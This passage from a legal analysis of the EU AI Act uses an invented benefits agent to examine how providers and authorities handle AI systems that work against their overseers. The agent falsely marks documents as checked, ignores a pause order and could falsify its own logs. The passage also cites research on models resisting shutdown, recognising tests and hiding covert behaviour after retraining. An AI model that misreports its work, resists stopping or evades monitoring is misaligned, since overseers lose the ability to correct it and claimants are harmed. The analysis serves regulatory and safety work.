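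The defence works only for measures that the provider identified before selling the system. If the city invented its own spot checks, they reduce the risk to claimants but do not make the product compliant. The measures must also be realistic for people to carry out. An instruction to reread every document behind every assessment would fail that test, since attention fades when people monitor a process that rarely needs them. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act requires providers to specify measures for deployers but does not clearly require deployers to put complex ones in place. If they are right, providers have good reason to build the most important protections into the product, because the law may not ensure that customers are diligent.

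### What a single episode proves

Suppose an authority knows only that the agent recorded one payslip as checked without opening it. Three explanations are possible, and they lead to different legal results.

The entry may come from a reproducible defect, such as software that writes "checked" whenever the network is slow. One episode is then enough to show that the product has failed to conform since the first sale, because every copy has the same flaw.

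The false entry may instead be a rare failure within limits that the firm tested and declared. Article 9(8), in Osborne Clarke's text, requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance and suited to the system's purpose. Suppose the firm declared at most one false entry in 10,000. At that rate, a month with 5,000 entries would produce an average of 0.5 false entries, with about a 39% chance of at least one. A single false entry therefore doesn't suggest that the declared rate is wrong. Four or more would, because the chance of that is only about 0.2%.

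This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and they often are not. One server failure could cause four false entries in an afternoon, so an authority should check when the errors occurred as well as how many there were. The threshold is also open to challenge. A firm cannot declare that one entry in five may be false and then claim to conform because the agent stays within that limit.

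A failed stop is stronger evidence than a false entry because people use the stop so rarely. Suppose the firm stopped the agent 300 times in testing without a failure, which is good evidence that the true failure rate is no more than about 1%. The city then uses the stop three times, and it fails once. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in three uses is about 3%. The authority would therefore have good reason to doubt that the tests matched real conditions, perhaps because the testers gave clearer orders than busy supervisors do.

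The third explanation is that the system has changed since its conformity assessment. The model firm may have updated the model, or the agent may have accumulated notes that now affect its work. If the agent firm made a substantial modification, it must assess the system again. If the model firm made the change, the agent firm remains the provider and must still supply a system that people can oversee. The original assessment may have been sound, which matters for blame and for any fine, but the product no longer conforms. To tell whether the defect is new, the agent firm needs a record of which model version ran on which day and a way to rerun the earlier version.

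Logs will not always show whether the requirement was breached. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging duty in Article 12 and still be no use as evidence about oversight, if nobody can tell how the recorded events relate to the legal question. A log that lists file accesses by time but not by claim would show that the agent opened some payslips that morning, but not whether it opened this household's payslip before recording it as checked. Even a well-structured record is only evidence towards a finding that oversight was possible, and it is weaker evidence if the agent can write to the log.

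An authority may have to test with people whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods from simple checklists to costly empirical studies. A checklist would establish that the benefits agent has a pause function and that the manual mentions automation bias. An empirical study could plant false entries among real ones, count how many the caseworkers catch on a normal working day, and have supervisors stop the agent mid-task. The checklist is much cheaper, but the agent in the invented case could pass it. Because some models behave differently when they recognise a test, the study would have to look as much like ordinary work as possible.

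In practice, the provider carries much of the burden, because it must keep technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, including an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. An authority with one well-documented episode can ask the provider which of the three explanations applies, and how it knows, without first proving the cause.

### A system that works against its overseers

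Article 14 seems to treat confusing interfaces and inattentive staff as the main threats to oversight. It responds with interface tools, warnings about over-reliance and a stop button. Gardhouse and colleagues say the article naively assumes that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Perez finds the same assumption in older law on stopping machines. The rules for escalators, chemical plants and railways anticipated disobedience by people but not by machines. Volkswagen's cars cheated in emissions tests because managers and engineers made them do so.

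On one reading, Article 14 does not cover a system that counteracts its overseers, because the drafters had passive products in mind and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models expressly addresses deception and models that people can no longer shut down. Resistance would then be a problem for the model's provider, and the firm providing the agent would meet Article 14 by supplying clear screens and a stop button that works on a cooperative system.

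The other reading focuses on the result Article 14 requires. People must be able to oversee the system and stop it, and the article makes no exception for failures the system itself causes. Point (a) refers to "unexpected performance" without limiting the cause. According to Recital 73, oversight measures should guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and a system that is "responsive to the human operator". This wording would be unnecessary if systems were expected to stay passive. A recital is not binding by itself, and this one calls for these measures only "where appropriate", but courts regularly use recitals to interpret ambiguous articles.

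The second reading is much stronger. Under the first, a provider would be in breach if its stop button jammed but not if its agent bypassed a working one, so the more dangerous product would escape the rule. The code of practice is voluntary and was written after the Act, so it cannot narrow Article 14. What the drafters failed to foresee explains the gaps in the article but does not determine which systems it covers.

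The Act requires the provider to build a stop, but Perez notes that it does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what follows if the stop fails. No public authority may operate the stop itself. Of the forty AI governance instruments in Perez's survey, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, target a system in operation. Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after filtering, nobody stopped the system. In most cases where a stop was possible in principle but absent, there was no legal authority to order one. In cases involving agents or physical harm, the technical means were usually missing instead. Incident databases include only what people report, so these percentages should not be taken as rates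 for all AI systems. Still, the result for agents suggests that the built-in stop in Article 14 addresses a real need.

The Act also does not specify how much resistance a provider must design for. Theoretical work on interruptible agents, which Perez reviews, suggests that a provider should not assume that an agent will let itself be stopped, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent keeps running. Orseau and Armstrong showed in 2016 that a system that learns from rewards can learn to avoid or seek interruptions, and that only some learning methods avoid this problem. Benavoli and colleagues proved that a designer cannot fix it by penalising disobedience heavily. On an ordinary numerical scale, a large enough reward for the task will outweigh any finite penalty, so the order to stop has to rank above every other goal, however valuable.

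Written instructions are weaker still. In the shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) than when it was in the user's message. The agent firm would naturally put a rule about pausing in the system prompt.

Resistance is probably not the most common problem in ordinary use. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks that Perez cites, models resisted shutdown at a rate of about 16%, far below the rates in experiments built to provoke it. Agents more often drifted past a limit through a series of small steps that looked sensible. Whether an agent resists, drifts or misunderstands, the means of stopping it has to rely on controls that it cannot alter, disable or get round. For example, the city could hold the credential that gives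 the benefits agent access to the payment file and be able to withdraw it at any moment. Once the city withdrew it, the agent could not change a payment, even if it ignored every typed instruction.

Such a control must also respond only to the people authorised to use it. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Article 14(4) gives the power to stop the system to the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", so the benefits agent's stop control would also be defective if a claimant could trigger it with a sentence hidden in an uploaded payslip.

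## Other requirements the behaviour may breach

A breach of Article 14 can be hard to prove from one episode, but the behaviour in the benefits case may also breach four other essential requirements. These are Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, Article 12 on logs, Article 9 on risk management, and Article 13 on the instructions that come with the product. An authority can check compliance with Articles 9 and 13 largely from the provider's documents, so it may find a breach before anyone has seen the agent misbehave.

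### Consistent performance and internal faults

Article 15(1), in Osborne Clarke's text, requires a high-risk system to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The provider must declare the accuracy levels in the instructions, so an authority can compare them with the system's performance in use. Suppose again that the agent firm declared at most one false "checked" entry in 10,000. The city compares three months of entries with the access log and finds 30 false ones among 15,000, when the declared rate would produce at most one or two. The authority can establish that the error rate is 20 times the declared maximum without knowing why the agent made the false entries.

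The firm may reply that it declared accuracy only for eligibility decisions, and that those were correct. It could defend this position because the Act does not define accuracy. But the agent's intended purpose includes opening documents and comparing them with the rules, and an agent that doesn't read the proof of income reaches the right decision only by chance.

Article 15(4) requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment, in particular those due to its interaction with people or other systems. This requirement fits stage 2 well if, for example, the supervisor's order to pause conflicts with an earlier instruction to finish the queue, and the agent follows the earlier one. The authority would have to show that there was an internal fault or inconsistency of this kind and that the firm left out a practicable safeguard.

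"As possible" means that the provider must use the safeguards that exist, not that the system must be perfect. The article mentions technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. An automatic comparison of entries with the access log and a second way to cut off the payment file would both count as technical redundancy.

### Whether the cybersecurity rule covers the system itself

Article 15(5) requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. This covers a claimant who hides instructions in an uploaded payslip, but not an agent that bypasses its own access restrictions, because a third party in law is a person or organisation, and the agent is the product being protected.

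Article 15(5) probably does not cover a system that acts against its own controls unless an outsider prompted it. It does list "model flaws" among the problems that technical solutions must address, where appropriate, and a learned tendency to bypass restrictions is a flaw in any ordinary sense. However, the paragraph begins with third parties, and "model flaws" comes at the end of a list of attacks, such as poisoned training data and manipulated inputs, so a court would probably take it to mean flaws that an attacker can exploit.

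This makes little difference to whether the product is lawful, because Articles 14 and 15(4) still apply, but it could affect what providers test. *prEN 18282*, a draft cybersecurity standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), describes its technical measures in nearly the same words as Article 15(5). A firm that worked only from that description would test whether an outsider can take over the benefits agent, but it might never test whether the agent, when blocked from a file, would use a password it had come across.

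### Logs that the system can falsify

Article 12 requires a system to allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, meaning an unacceptable potential to harm health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also help the provider and the deployer monitor the system.

The legal effect of a false entry depends on which record contains it. In stage 1, the agent's assessment is false, but the access log, which ordinary software writes, is accurate. If staff can match each file access to a claim, the system does not also breach Article 12.

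Suppose instead that the agent writes the only log, and "payslip opened" appears there too. This design breaches Article 12, because nobody can use a log to identify a risk if the component that creates the risk also controls what the log contains. The firm could argue that Article 12 requires only the capability to record events, which the log has, but an entry about something that never happened does not record an event. The authority has to prove that the agent controls the only record, and the false entry is useful evidence of why that matters. An isolated wrong timestamp in an independent log would not be enough to establish a breach.

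CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft standard on logging, supports this reading, although it is not binding and may still change. It describes traceability as being able to reconstruct enough from the automatic logs for an authority or provider to verify that the system stayed within its intended purpose. They cannot verify this from a log that repeats the agent's own claims. The draft also counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. This would include a document that the agent never opened and a pause that never took effect, so a provider following the draft should consider logging both.

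The Act requires providers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, subject to other laws. If the harm could be irreversible, the draft would also require them to keep the logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause, even if that takes longer. For example, a household that loses a benefit may need more than six months to discover that the agent never opened its documents.

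### Risks the provider should have foreseen

Article 9 requires the provider to identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" that the system can pose to health, safety or fundamental rights, take measures against them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. An authority would look for the breach in the provider's risk management documents. These may omit the risk that the system will report falsely or fail to stop when told to, or they may include it without an adequate response.

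The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but not "reasonably foreseeable risk". The natural meaning is a risk that a competent provider would think of, given what is publicly known about the parts it uses, including published test results. If the model firm has reported that its model sometimes claims to have done checks it has not done, the agent firm can hardly argue that false "checked" entries were unforeseeable. The evidence that an agent will ignore a pause is weaker, because clear instructions removed most of the resistance in the shutdown experiments, but a risk can be foreseeable even if it is unlikely.

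The firm might rely on a draft standard, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). *AI Risk Management* defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include research at an experimental stage. That definition helps to decide which countermeasures an authority can expect, but it does not allow a provider to ignore a published hazard just because researchers found it in a laboratory.

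Article 9 does not require the firm to assume the worst either. If the firm tested for false entries under realistic conditions, found almost none and documented the result, it has a good case that it analysed the risk properly, even if false entries later prove more common in use. But once reports from the city show a higher rate, the risk is known and the firm must revise its analysis, because Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life.

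Article 9(3) limits these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by providing adequate technical information. The agent firm's argument that nobody can yet make a model report its work truthfully does not take the risk outside Article 9 either, because Article 9(3) refers to the whole system and covers mitigation as well as elimination. Blocking unverified "checked" labels would reduce the risk without changing the model. Article 9(5) also requires appropriate controls for "risks that cannot be eliminated", so Article 9(3) cannot exclude every risk that remains after training.

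The limit in Article 9(3) excludes some risks. If the city later cuts its staff so far that nobody reads the agent's warnings, the firm may have no reasonable way to design around that. Read literally, the limit might also exclude the risk that an agent could defeat every control a provider could reasonably build. It would be perverse to leave a risk out of the provider's analysis because it is too hard to control. But this would not make the product lawful, because the limit applies only to "the risks referred to in this Article", and Article 14 would still require a system that people can oversee and stop.

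### Tendencies left out of the instructions

Article 13(3)(b)(iii) requires the instructions for use to state "any known or foreseeable circumstance" of intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse that may lead to the risks covered by Article 9(2). An authority must show that the provider knew of the circumstance or could have foreseen it, that it may lead to such a risk, and that the instructions omit it. Leaving out a known tendency to mislead operators is therefore a breach from the day the provider supplies the system, even if the system has not yet misled anyone.

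Evidence of what the provider knew may be in its test reports, its customer support records or the safety document that the model firm published. A provider that did not know of a circumstance may still be in breach if it could have foreseen it. The provision uses "foreseeable" rather than "reasonably foreseeable", but its reference to Article 9(2) makes it doubtful that the standard is much stricter.

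The firm would probably have to disclose a tendency in the instructions even if it is a property of the agent rather than a "circumstance" such as a slow network or a blurred scan. Article 13(3)(b) also requires the instructions to describe the system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance", and Article 13(2) requires them to be complete and correct. A useful warning would give both the tendency and its trigger, because caseworkers can't act on a general statement that AI can make mistakes. For example, the firm could explain in the manual that the agent sometimes marks a document as checked without opening it when the server is slow, give the rate found in testing, and tell caseworkers how to compare the entry with the log.

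Article 9(5) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to use controls and information for the risks that remain. A warning in the manual therefore does not excuse a defect that the provider could have fixed, such as the system falsely labelling items as "checked".

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards are meant to make these broad requirements specific. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that follows a standard referenced in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to conform, which shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If the agent firm had followed a referenced logging standard, for example, the authority would have to show why the agent's logs still fell short of Article 12.

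The European Commission requests the standards, and CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, draft them in a joint committee. National standards bodies then comment and vote in a stage called the enquiry. After a standard is published, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the Act before submitting it for reference in the Official Journal. The standard creates the presumption of conformity only once that reference is published.

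The presumption also extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. A standard that does not address false reports by the system would give the agent firm little protection in a dispute about them. Under Article 17(1)(e), a provider must document how it will meet any requirement that the harmonised standards do not fully cover.

In early October 2026, the standards on risk management, logging, transparency and human oversight are all still drafts, so none of them creates a presumption:

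- **Risk management (prEN 18228).** The enquiry began on 7 May 2026, and CEN's *AI Risk Management* catalogue entry gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. In Germany, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) notice, from the national standards body, invites comments until 11 November 2026.
- **Logging (prEN 18229-1).** This draft formerly covered transparency and human oversight too, but the committee has since split it. CEN opened the enquiry on the logging part on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027.
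- **Transparency (prEN 18229-2).** StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists this as a separate part but gives no enquiry date.
- **Human oversight (prEN 18229-3).** DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) notice records publication of the draft on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October.

The standards were originally due in April 2025, but the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union. If CEN keeps to its current dates, the Commission will have about eight months to review the risk management standard and six to review the logging standard before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

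No heading in the published contents lists for the risk management, logging and human oversight drafts mentions a system that misleads or resists its overseers. The closest headings in the contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) concern reaction times, cases where people cannot technically intervene in real time, testing for automation bias, and the transition to a safe state. The drafts could still contain a relevant rule under a general heading, such as the identification of risk scenarios.

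If the draft standards leave a gap, comments submitted during the enquiry may not close it in time. CEN and CENELEC (2025) describe an exceptional measure under which they skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments to the next version. The first edition could then create a presumption of conformity even though the gap remains.

The European Commission had not published its guidelines on the high-risk requirements by late May 2026. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, help providers and authorities decide whether a system is high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, a law-firm note by Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), confirms that the draft covers only classification and that guidance on compliance is to follow. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has issued practical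 recommendations on human oversight for use until the harmonised standards are ready, but following them creates no presumption of conformity.

Without referenced standards, an authority has to build its case from the articles themselves:

| Behaviour or omission | Requirement | What the authority must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes false "checked" entries more often than declared | Article 15(1) | Accuracy in use falls short of the declared or appropriate level |
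| The agent continues after an order to pause | Article 15(4) | An internal fault or inconsistency caused this, and the provider left out a practicable safeguard |
| The agent obeys instructions hidden in a claimant's document | Article 15(5) | An outsider exploited a vulnerability that the provider should have protected against |
| The agent can falsify the only log | Article 12 | The logging design does not let people identify situations that may present a risk |
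| The provider does not analyse or adequately treat a tendency to misreport or ignore orders | Article 9 | The risk was known or reasonably foreseeable, and design or information could reasonably have reduced it |
| The provider omits that tendency from the instructions | Article 13 | The provider knew or could have foreseen it, and it may lead to a relevant risk |

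## Corrective action and the duty to report a risk before harm

If the agent firm has reason to think the benefits agent breaches one of these requirements, it must repair the agent or take it out of use, even if no household has lost money. If the agent also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must be told. These duties are in Articles 20 and 26 of the AI Act, and Article 72 requires the monitoring that should reveal such problems. It can be hard to tell when the duties begin, because an agent that misreports its own work distorts the evidence that would trigger them.

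### Duties of the provider and the deployer

Article 20(1), in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, applies to a provider that considers, or has "reason to consider", that its high-risk system does not conform with the Act. The provider must immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. Withdrawal only stops further supply, so if a city already runs the agent, the firm has to repair it or switch it off.

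Article 20(2) requires a provider that becomes aware that its system presents a risk to immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer if the deployer reported the problem, and inform the authority.

The Omnibus left the deployer's duties in Article 26(5) unchanged. The city must monitor the agent on the basis of the instructions for use. If it has reason to consider that using the agent as instructed may result in the agent presenting a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. The city may have to report before the firm does, because the firm's duty under Article 20(2) arises only once it knows of the risk.

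Article 26(5), read literally, does not cover a risk that arises only because the city ignored the instructions. If the manual requires a daily comparison of entries with the access log and the city has never done this, it should start. If the risk remains after that, the city must report it and suspend the agent. Article 26(5) makes no exception for essential services, so the city needs enough trained staff to assess claims by hand while the agent is off.

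Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, rather than wait for complaints, so that it can evaluate whether the system still complies. The Omnibus kept this duty, but the Commission must now issue guidance that includes a template for the monitoring plan, instead of adopting a binding template by February 2026 as originally required. This leaves providers more freedom to decide what they monitor.

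That freedom matters for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. This criticism applies more to the conformity assessment, which mostly covers the system before sale, than to Article 72. But the authority sees a system only occasionally, so it depends heavily on how well the provider monitors the system.

| Provision | Who must act | Trigger | Required action |
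|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20(1) | Provider | Reason to consider that the system does not conform | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and deployers |
| Article 20(2) | Provider | The system presents a risk and the provider knows it | Investigate the causes and inform the authority |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Reason to consider that use as instructed may create such a risk | Inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use |
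| Article 72 | Provider | None, because the duty is continuous | Collect and analyse data on performance |
| Article 79 | Authority | Sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk | Evaluate the system and order correction if it does not comply |
| Article 82 | Authority | A finding that a compliant high-risk system still presents a risk | Order measures that remove the risk |

### How misled reviewers increase risk

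Risk in the sense of Article 3(2) can rise even if the agent makes no more mistakes than before, because the probability of harm also depends on how many mistakes people catch.

Suppose the agent decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 wrong. Caseworkers with accurate records catch 90% of the errors, so 20 wrong decisions reach households. Caseworkers who rely on false "checked" entries catch only 40%, so 120 reach households, six times as many, even though the agent's error rate is 2% in both cases. In general, N × e × (1 − c) wrong decisions reach households, where N is the number of decisions, e the agent's error rate and c the share of errors that caseworkers catch.

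A better model would not easily make up for this. If the firm halved the agent's errors from 200 to 100 but reviewers still caught only 40% of them, 60 errors would get through, three times the original 20. To get back to 20, the firm would have to cut the agent's errors to about 33.

An average catch rate can also hide which errors reviewers miss. Suppose half of the 200 errors come from documents that the agent marked "checked" but never opened. Reviewers trust the entries and catch none of these errors, but they catch 80% of the other 100, so the overall rate is still 40%. If the firm tested reviewers only with ordinary mistakes, such as misread figures, it would measure a catch rate of 80% and would not learn that reviewers miss the errors behind false entries.

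A failed pause adds to the risk by prolonging it. If the agent decides 500 claims a day, about six wrong decisions get through daily at the lower catch rate. If the supervisor's pause fails and the firm takes ten working days to disable the agent, about 60 get through, nearly all of which a working pause would have prevented.

### When the risk is more than "reasonable and acceptable"

The duty to inform the authority depends on whether an AI system presents a risk under Article 79(1), which takes its definition from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the general law on market surveillance of products. A product presents a risk if it has the potential to affect protected interests adversely "to a degree which goes beyond that considered reasonable and acceptable", given its intended purpose and the normal or reasonably foreseeable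 conditions of use. A higher risk therefore does not trigger the duty unless it passes this threshold. For AI systems, the relevant interests are health, safety and fundamental rights. The definition covers potential effects, so a system can present a risk before anyone has been harmed.

Neither law gives a numerical limit. The firm can start with its own risk management file, because Article 9 requires it to judge the remaining risk acceptable before it sells the agent. If the firm accepted 20 wrong decisions in 10,000 on the assumption that reviewers would catch 90% of errors, 120 exceeds that limit. But the firm cannot settle the matter by writing a limit of 120 into the file, because the definition does not make the provider's opinion decisive.

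Severity matters as much as the number of errors. Even 120 errors might be tolerable if each overpaid a household by three euros, but 20 would be hard to defend if each stopped the income of a household without savings. Article 79(2) requires authorities to pay particular attention to systems that present a risk to vulnerable groups, and people who claim means-tested benefits often belong to one.

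The firm might reply that caseworkers without the agent let 150 wrong decisions through, so even the defective agent is an improvement. An authority should take this seriously, because removing the agent could leave claimants worse off. However, the firm sold a product whose work caseworkers were meant to be able to check, and the authority has to judge the risk against that purpose. The firm could also remove most of the added risk cheaply by blocking unverified "checked" labels.

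The ease of a repair probably counts in judging whether a risk is "reasonable", though this is open to argument. It is difficult to make that judgment without asking how easily the provider could have avoided the risk. Regulation 2019/1020 has a separate category of "serious risk", which calls for rapid intervention. Under Article 19(2), the feasibility of a safer design is no ground for placing a product in that category, but the regulation does not extend this rule to ordinary risk.

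On these figures, the benefits agent presents a risk. The increase is large, it affects people's basic income, and the firm could easily have prevented it. A fall in the catch rate from 90% to 85% would be a much weaker case. It would let 30 wrong decisions through instead of 20, and reviewers' performance may vary that much between a quiet month and a busy one.

Some breaches present no risk of this kind. If the firm forgot to affix the CE marking to an otherwise sound agent, it would have to correct the omission under Article 20(1) but would have no risk to report under Article 20(2). A breach of the human oversight requirement will more often present a risk, because oversight is meant to prevent or minimise harm.

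### Whether a risk is reportable without a breach

Article 20(2) requires the provider to inform the authority "in particular, of the nature of the non-compliance". A firm that believes its agent meets every requirement could argue that it has no non-compliance to describe and so nothing to report. The article's structure gives this argument some support, because paragraph 1 concerns systems that do not conform, and "the high-risk AI system" in paragraph 2 could refer back to them. The Act also covers compliant but risky systems in Article 82, which gives powers to authorities and does not mention a report by the provider.

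The opposing argument is that the duty applies when a system "presents a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1)", whether or not the system is compliant. That definition does not mention compliance, and Article 82 confirms that a compliant system can present a risk. The phrase "in particular" introduces non-compliance as something the report should describe if it exists, and would be an odd way to add a second condition.

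The deployer's duty also suggests that Article 20(2) does not require a breach. Under Article 26(5), the city must inform the authority of a possible risk without first establishing a breach. If Article 20(2) required one, the city would have to report a dangerous but compliant agent, while the firm that built it and knows most about it would not.

Older product law also separates the two questions. Article 4(3) of Regulation 2019/1020, which covers toys, machinery and certain other products, requires the responsible company to inform the authorities when it has reason to believe that a product presents a risk. A separate point deals with remedying non-compliance. Article 4 does not apply to the benefits agent, but it shows that EU legislators have treated risk alone as enough to require a report.

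The better reading is therefore that a provider must report a risk even if it disputes the breach. This matters in practice because a breach can be hard to prove from a single episode, as the discussion of Article 14 showed. The agent firm should report the rise in undetected errors, and it can explain in the same report why it thinks the agent complies. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a provider that takes the narrower reading could be fined for not reporting.

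### What gives a provider "reason to consider" a breach

"Reason to consider" is an objective test that requires much less than proof. It depends on what the available evidence would suggest to a competent provider, so the firm cannot escape the duty by disbelieving the evidence.

However, the firm's usual evidence may be misleading. If it monitors the agent through a weekly summary that the agent writes, the firm cannot tell from "no anomalies found" whether the agent worked properly or misreported its work.

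Counting the corrections that caseworkers make is more independent, but it can also mislead. In the numerical example, reviewers with accurate records correct 180 of the 200 errors, while misled reviewers correct 80. Six times as many wrong decisions would therefore reach households (120 instead of 20), but a dashboard that tracked corrections would show a fall of more than half, which the firm could easily mistake for an improvement in the agent.

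To evaluate "continuous compliance" as Article 72 requires, the firm needs some evidence that neither the agent nor the people it misleads have influenced. The most useful source is an access log that the agent cannot alter. Successful appeals, complaints from claimants and a second review of a random sample of decisions would also help. Appeals and complaints miss some errors, since many people do not appeal and a claimant who is paid too much has little reason to complain.

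The sample has to be large enough to support the claim the firm wants to make. To declare a rate of one false entry in 10,000 with about 95% confidence, the firm would have to check about 30,000 entries and find none false. Software can compare that many entries with a log, which would be impractical by hand.

One mismatch between an entry and the log may fall within the declared limits, but it gives the firm reason to look further, and Article 72 obliges it to analyse what it finds. If the comparison finds more false entries than the declared rate allows, the firm has reason to consider a breach and must act immediately, even if it does not yet know the cause. A failed pause should usually be enough by itself to trigger the same duty, unless the firm can promptly show that another stop procedure worked.

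Published test results for the underlying model are also evidence, though weaker. If the model firm reports that its model sometimes claims to have done checks it has not done, the agent firm should ask whether its own controls catch such claims. If software already blocks unverified entries, the finding about the model does not suggest that the agent is in breach.

Under Article 20(2), a provider's duty to inform the authority begins only when it "becomes aware" of the risk. A provider would gain little in law by monitoring less to avoid this duty, because inadequate monitoring breaches Article 72 and the city can make the provider aware at any time by reporting the problem. A provider that receives a supervisor's report with the relevant log extracts cannot plausibly say later that it did not know.

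### Whether retraining counts as correction

The agent firm may have the model retrained in response to the false entries. Retraining can fix the behaviour, but it can also leave it in place and make it harder to detect. That may be part of what happened in the experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, where training against covert behaviour also made the models more aware of being tested.

Suppose the agent made 200 false entries in every 10,000, both in tests and in use at the benefits office. After retraining, it makes 10 in tests and 150 at the office. False entries have fallen by 95% in the firm's tests but by only 25% in the caseworkers' daily work. If the firm resumes supply based on the test results, it will sell a product that is still defective.

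The behaviour can also change form. If the firm rewards the model in training whenever its entries match the access log, the model may learn to open every document without using its contents. Each "opened" entry would then be true, but the payslip would still not affect the assessment. To detect this, the firm could plant documents that should change the result, such as a payslip with a much higher income, and check whether the assessment changes.

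Whether such retraining is a corrective action depends on whether the legal test is its purpose or its result. Regulation 2019/1020 defines corrective action as any action "to bring any non-compliance to an end". A sincere attempt that fails may fit this definition, as the firm could argue, but it does not discharge the firm's duty. Article 20(1) of the AI Act requires the actions "necessary" to bring the system into conformity, and Article 16(5) of Regulation 2019/1020 requires authorities to restrict, withdraw or recall a product if the non-compliance or risk persists.

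The provider also needs to show that the whole system, meaning the agent with all its controls, gives caseworkers reliable information and stops when they tell it to. It does not need to prove that the model has lost every tendency to misreport, which nobody can currently do. A control outside the model is easier to verify than a change inside it. For example, if ordinary software blocks the "checked" label when there is no matching file access, an engineer can test that software to show that it works, whatever the model has learned.

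A sensible correction would therefore begin with containment. On the first day, the firm could remove the "checked" label from the screen, or the city could withdraw the agent's access to the payment file. The firm could then add the automatic comparison with the log and retrain the model if the remaining errors justify it. Finally, it would measure the rate of false entries in ordinary use, using records that the agent cannot change. Before retraining, the firm should save a copy of the old version, which is the best evidence of what went wrong. After a serious incident, the Act restricts changes that could affect a later evaluation of its causes, but Article 20 contains no such rule for the period before harm.

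Warnings alone are rarely enough. Under Article 16(4) of Regulation 2019/1020, an authority may require them only if the product is liable to present a risk in certain conditions or to certain end users. A warning could serve as an interim measure if the agent makes false entries only when the server is slow, but it would be inadequate if they could appear in any assessment.

The agent firm may be unable to retrain a model that belongs to another company. Article 25(4) requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the agent firm needs to comply. If the contract gives the agent firm no way to have the model changed, it must still address the defect, either by using controls outside the model or by switching to another model.

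A repair may also require a new conformity assessment if it counts as a substantial modification. The definition does not distinguish between improvements and harmful changes, so extensive retraining could qualify even if its purpose is to restore compliance. A provider can reduce the resulting delay by describing likely repairs, and the tests each must pass, in the original assessment.

The Act does not say when the city may start using the agent again. Article 26(5) requires suspension when there is reason to consider that a risk may arise, so the city can logically resume use once that reason no longer exists. It should not rely only on the firm's assurance, and could first run the agent on closed cases and compare the agent's entries with the log.

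This gap extends beyond the EU. Perez found that none of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed fully explains what must be preserved after a stop or when operation may resume. In his example from June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models after a US government order. It restored access in stages after training a classifier that blocked the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order. A staged return is better than an all-or-nothing restart, but blocking one bypass is little evidence that others would be blocked. The benefits agent poses the same problem if the firm tests only the kind of false entry that the city happened to find.

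### What the authority can order

An authority must evaluate a system under Article 79(2) if it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. It does not have to wait for the provider's report. Under Article 85, anyone, including a claimant or a caseworker, can complain if they have grounds to consider that the Act has been infringed.

To find out what happened, the authority can demand documents, inspect premises without notice and obtain a product under a cover identity. Article 74(12) gives it full access, where relevant and necessary, to the provider's documentation and the data used to train and test the system. The authority can ask for source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and the other evidence has proved insufficient. If it cannot get the information it needs about another firm's general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office to enforce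 access.

Buying the agent under a cover identity would prevent the firm from preparing a special version for the authority, but the model could still recognise a test by its content. The authority would therefore get more realistic results by examining records from ordinary use or, with the city's agreement, inserting test claims into the normal flow of work.

If the authority finds that the agent does not comply, it must without undue delay require the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if a relevant sectoral law sets a shorter limit. The firm must correct every affected system it has made available in the Union, so it cannot repair the agent for only one city. If the firm does not take adequate action in time, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict or prohibit supply, or to withdraw or recall the agent.

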